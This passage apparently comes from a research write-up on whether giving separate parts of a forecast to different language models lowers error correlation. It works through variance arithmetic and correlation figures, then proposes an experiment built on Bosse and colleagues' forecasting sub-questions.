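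The comparisons do limit how much mixing models can achieve. A model's error on each part can be treated as the sum of a component that other models share and a component of its own. When one model estimates two parts, both components can make its errors correlated. Giving one part to another model removes only the correlation that comes from the first model's own components. If the errors of two models on the same question have correlation r, a model's own component accounts for 1 − r of its error variance. Changing models can therefore lower the correlation between the errors on two parts by at most 1 − r, assuming that the errors have equal variance and that different models' own components are unrelated.

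Given Spiro's mean correlation of 0.77, changing models could lower the correlation by at most 0.23, or about 0.5 after the rough correction for unpredictable outcomes. For small models on Fermi questions, the correlation was 0.59 between different models and 0.91 between copies of the same model. Fresh copies already have independent scatter, so changing models could lower the correlation by at most the difference, 0.32.

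In the earlier example, four factors are each typically wrong by a factor of 2, and their product is typically wrong by a factor of 9 when the error correlation is 0.5. Lowering the correlation by 0.32 would reduce the product's typical error to a factor of about 6. But this gain would disappear if using weaker models for some parts raised the typical error in each factor from 2 to 2.4. And if the correlation came from a belief that all the models had learned, using different models would not reduce it.

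Mixing models is more promising when errors are slips in carrying out instructions, since different models had trouble with different steps of the same puzzle. For forecasts, a researcher could measure the benefit using the sub-questions from Bosse and colleagues' experiment, which came with rules for deciding their outcomes. Several models could forecast each sub-question, with the same research in one condition and separate research in another. The researcher could then compare how strongly errors in different parts are correlated when one model answers them all and when different models do. Even perfect forecasters would have somewhat correlated errors, because the events may be related, but the outcomes would be the same in every condition.
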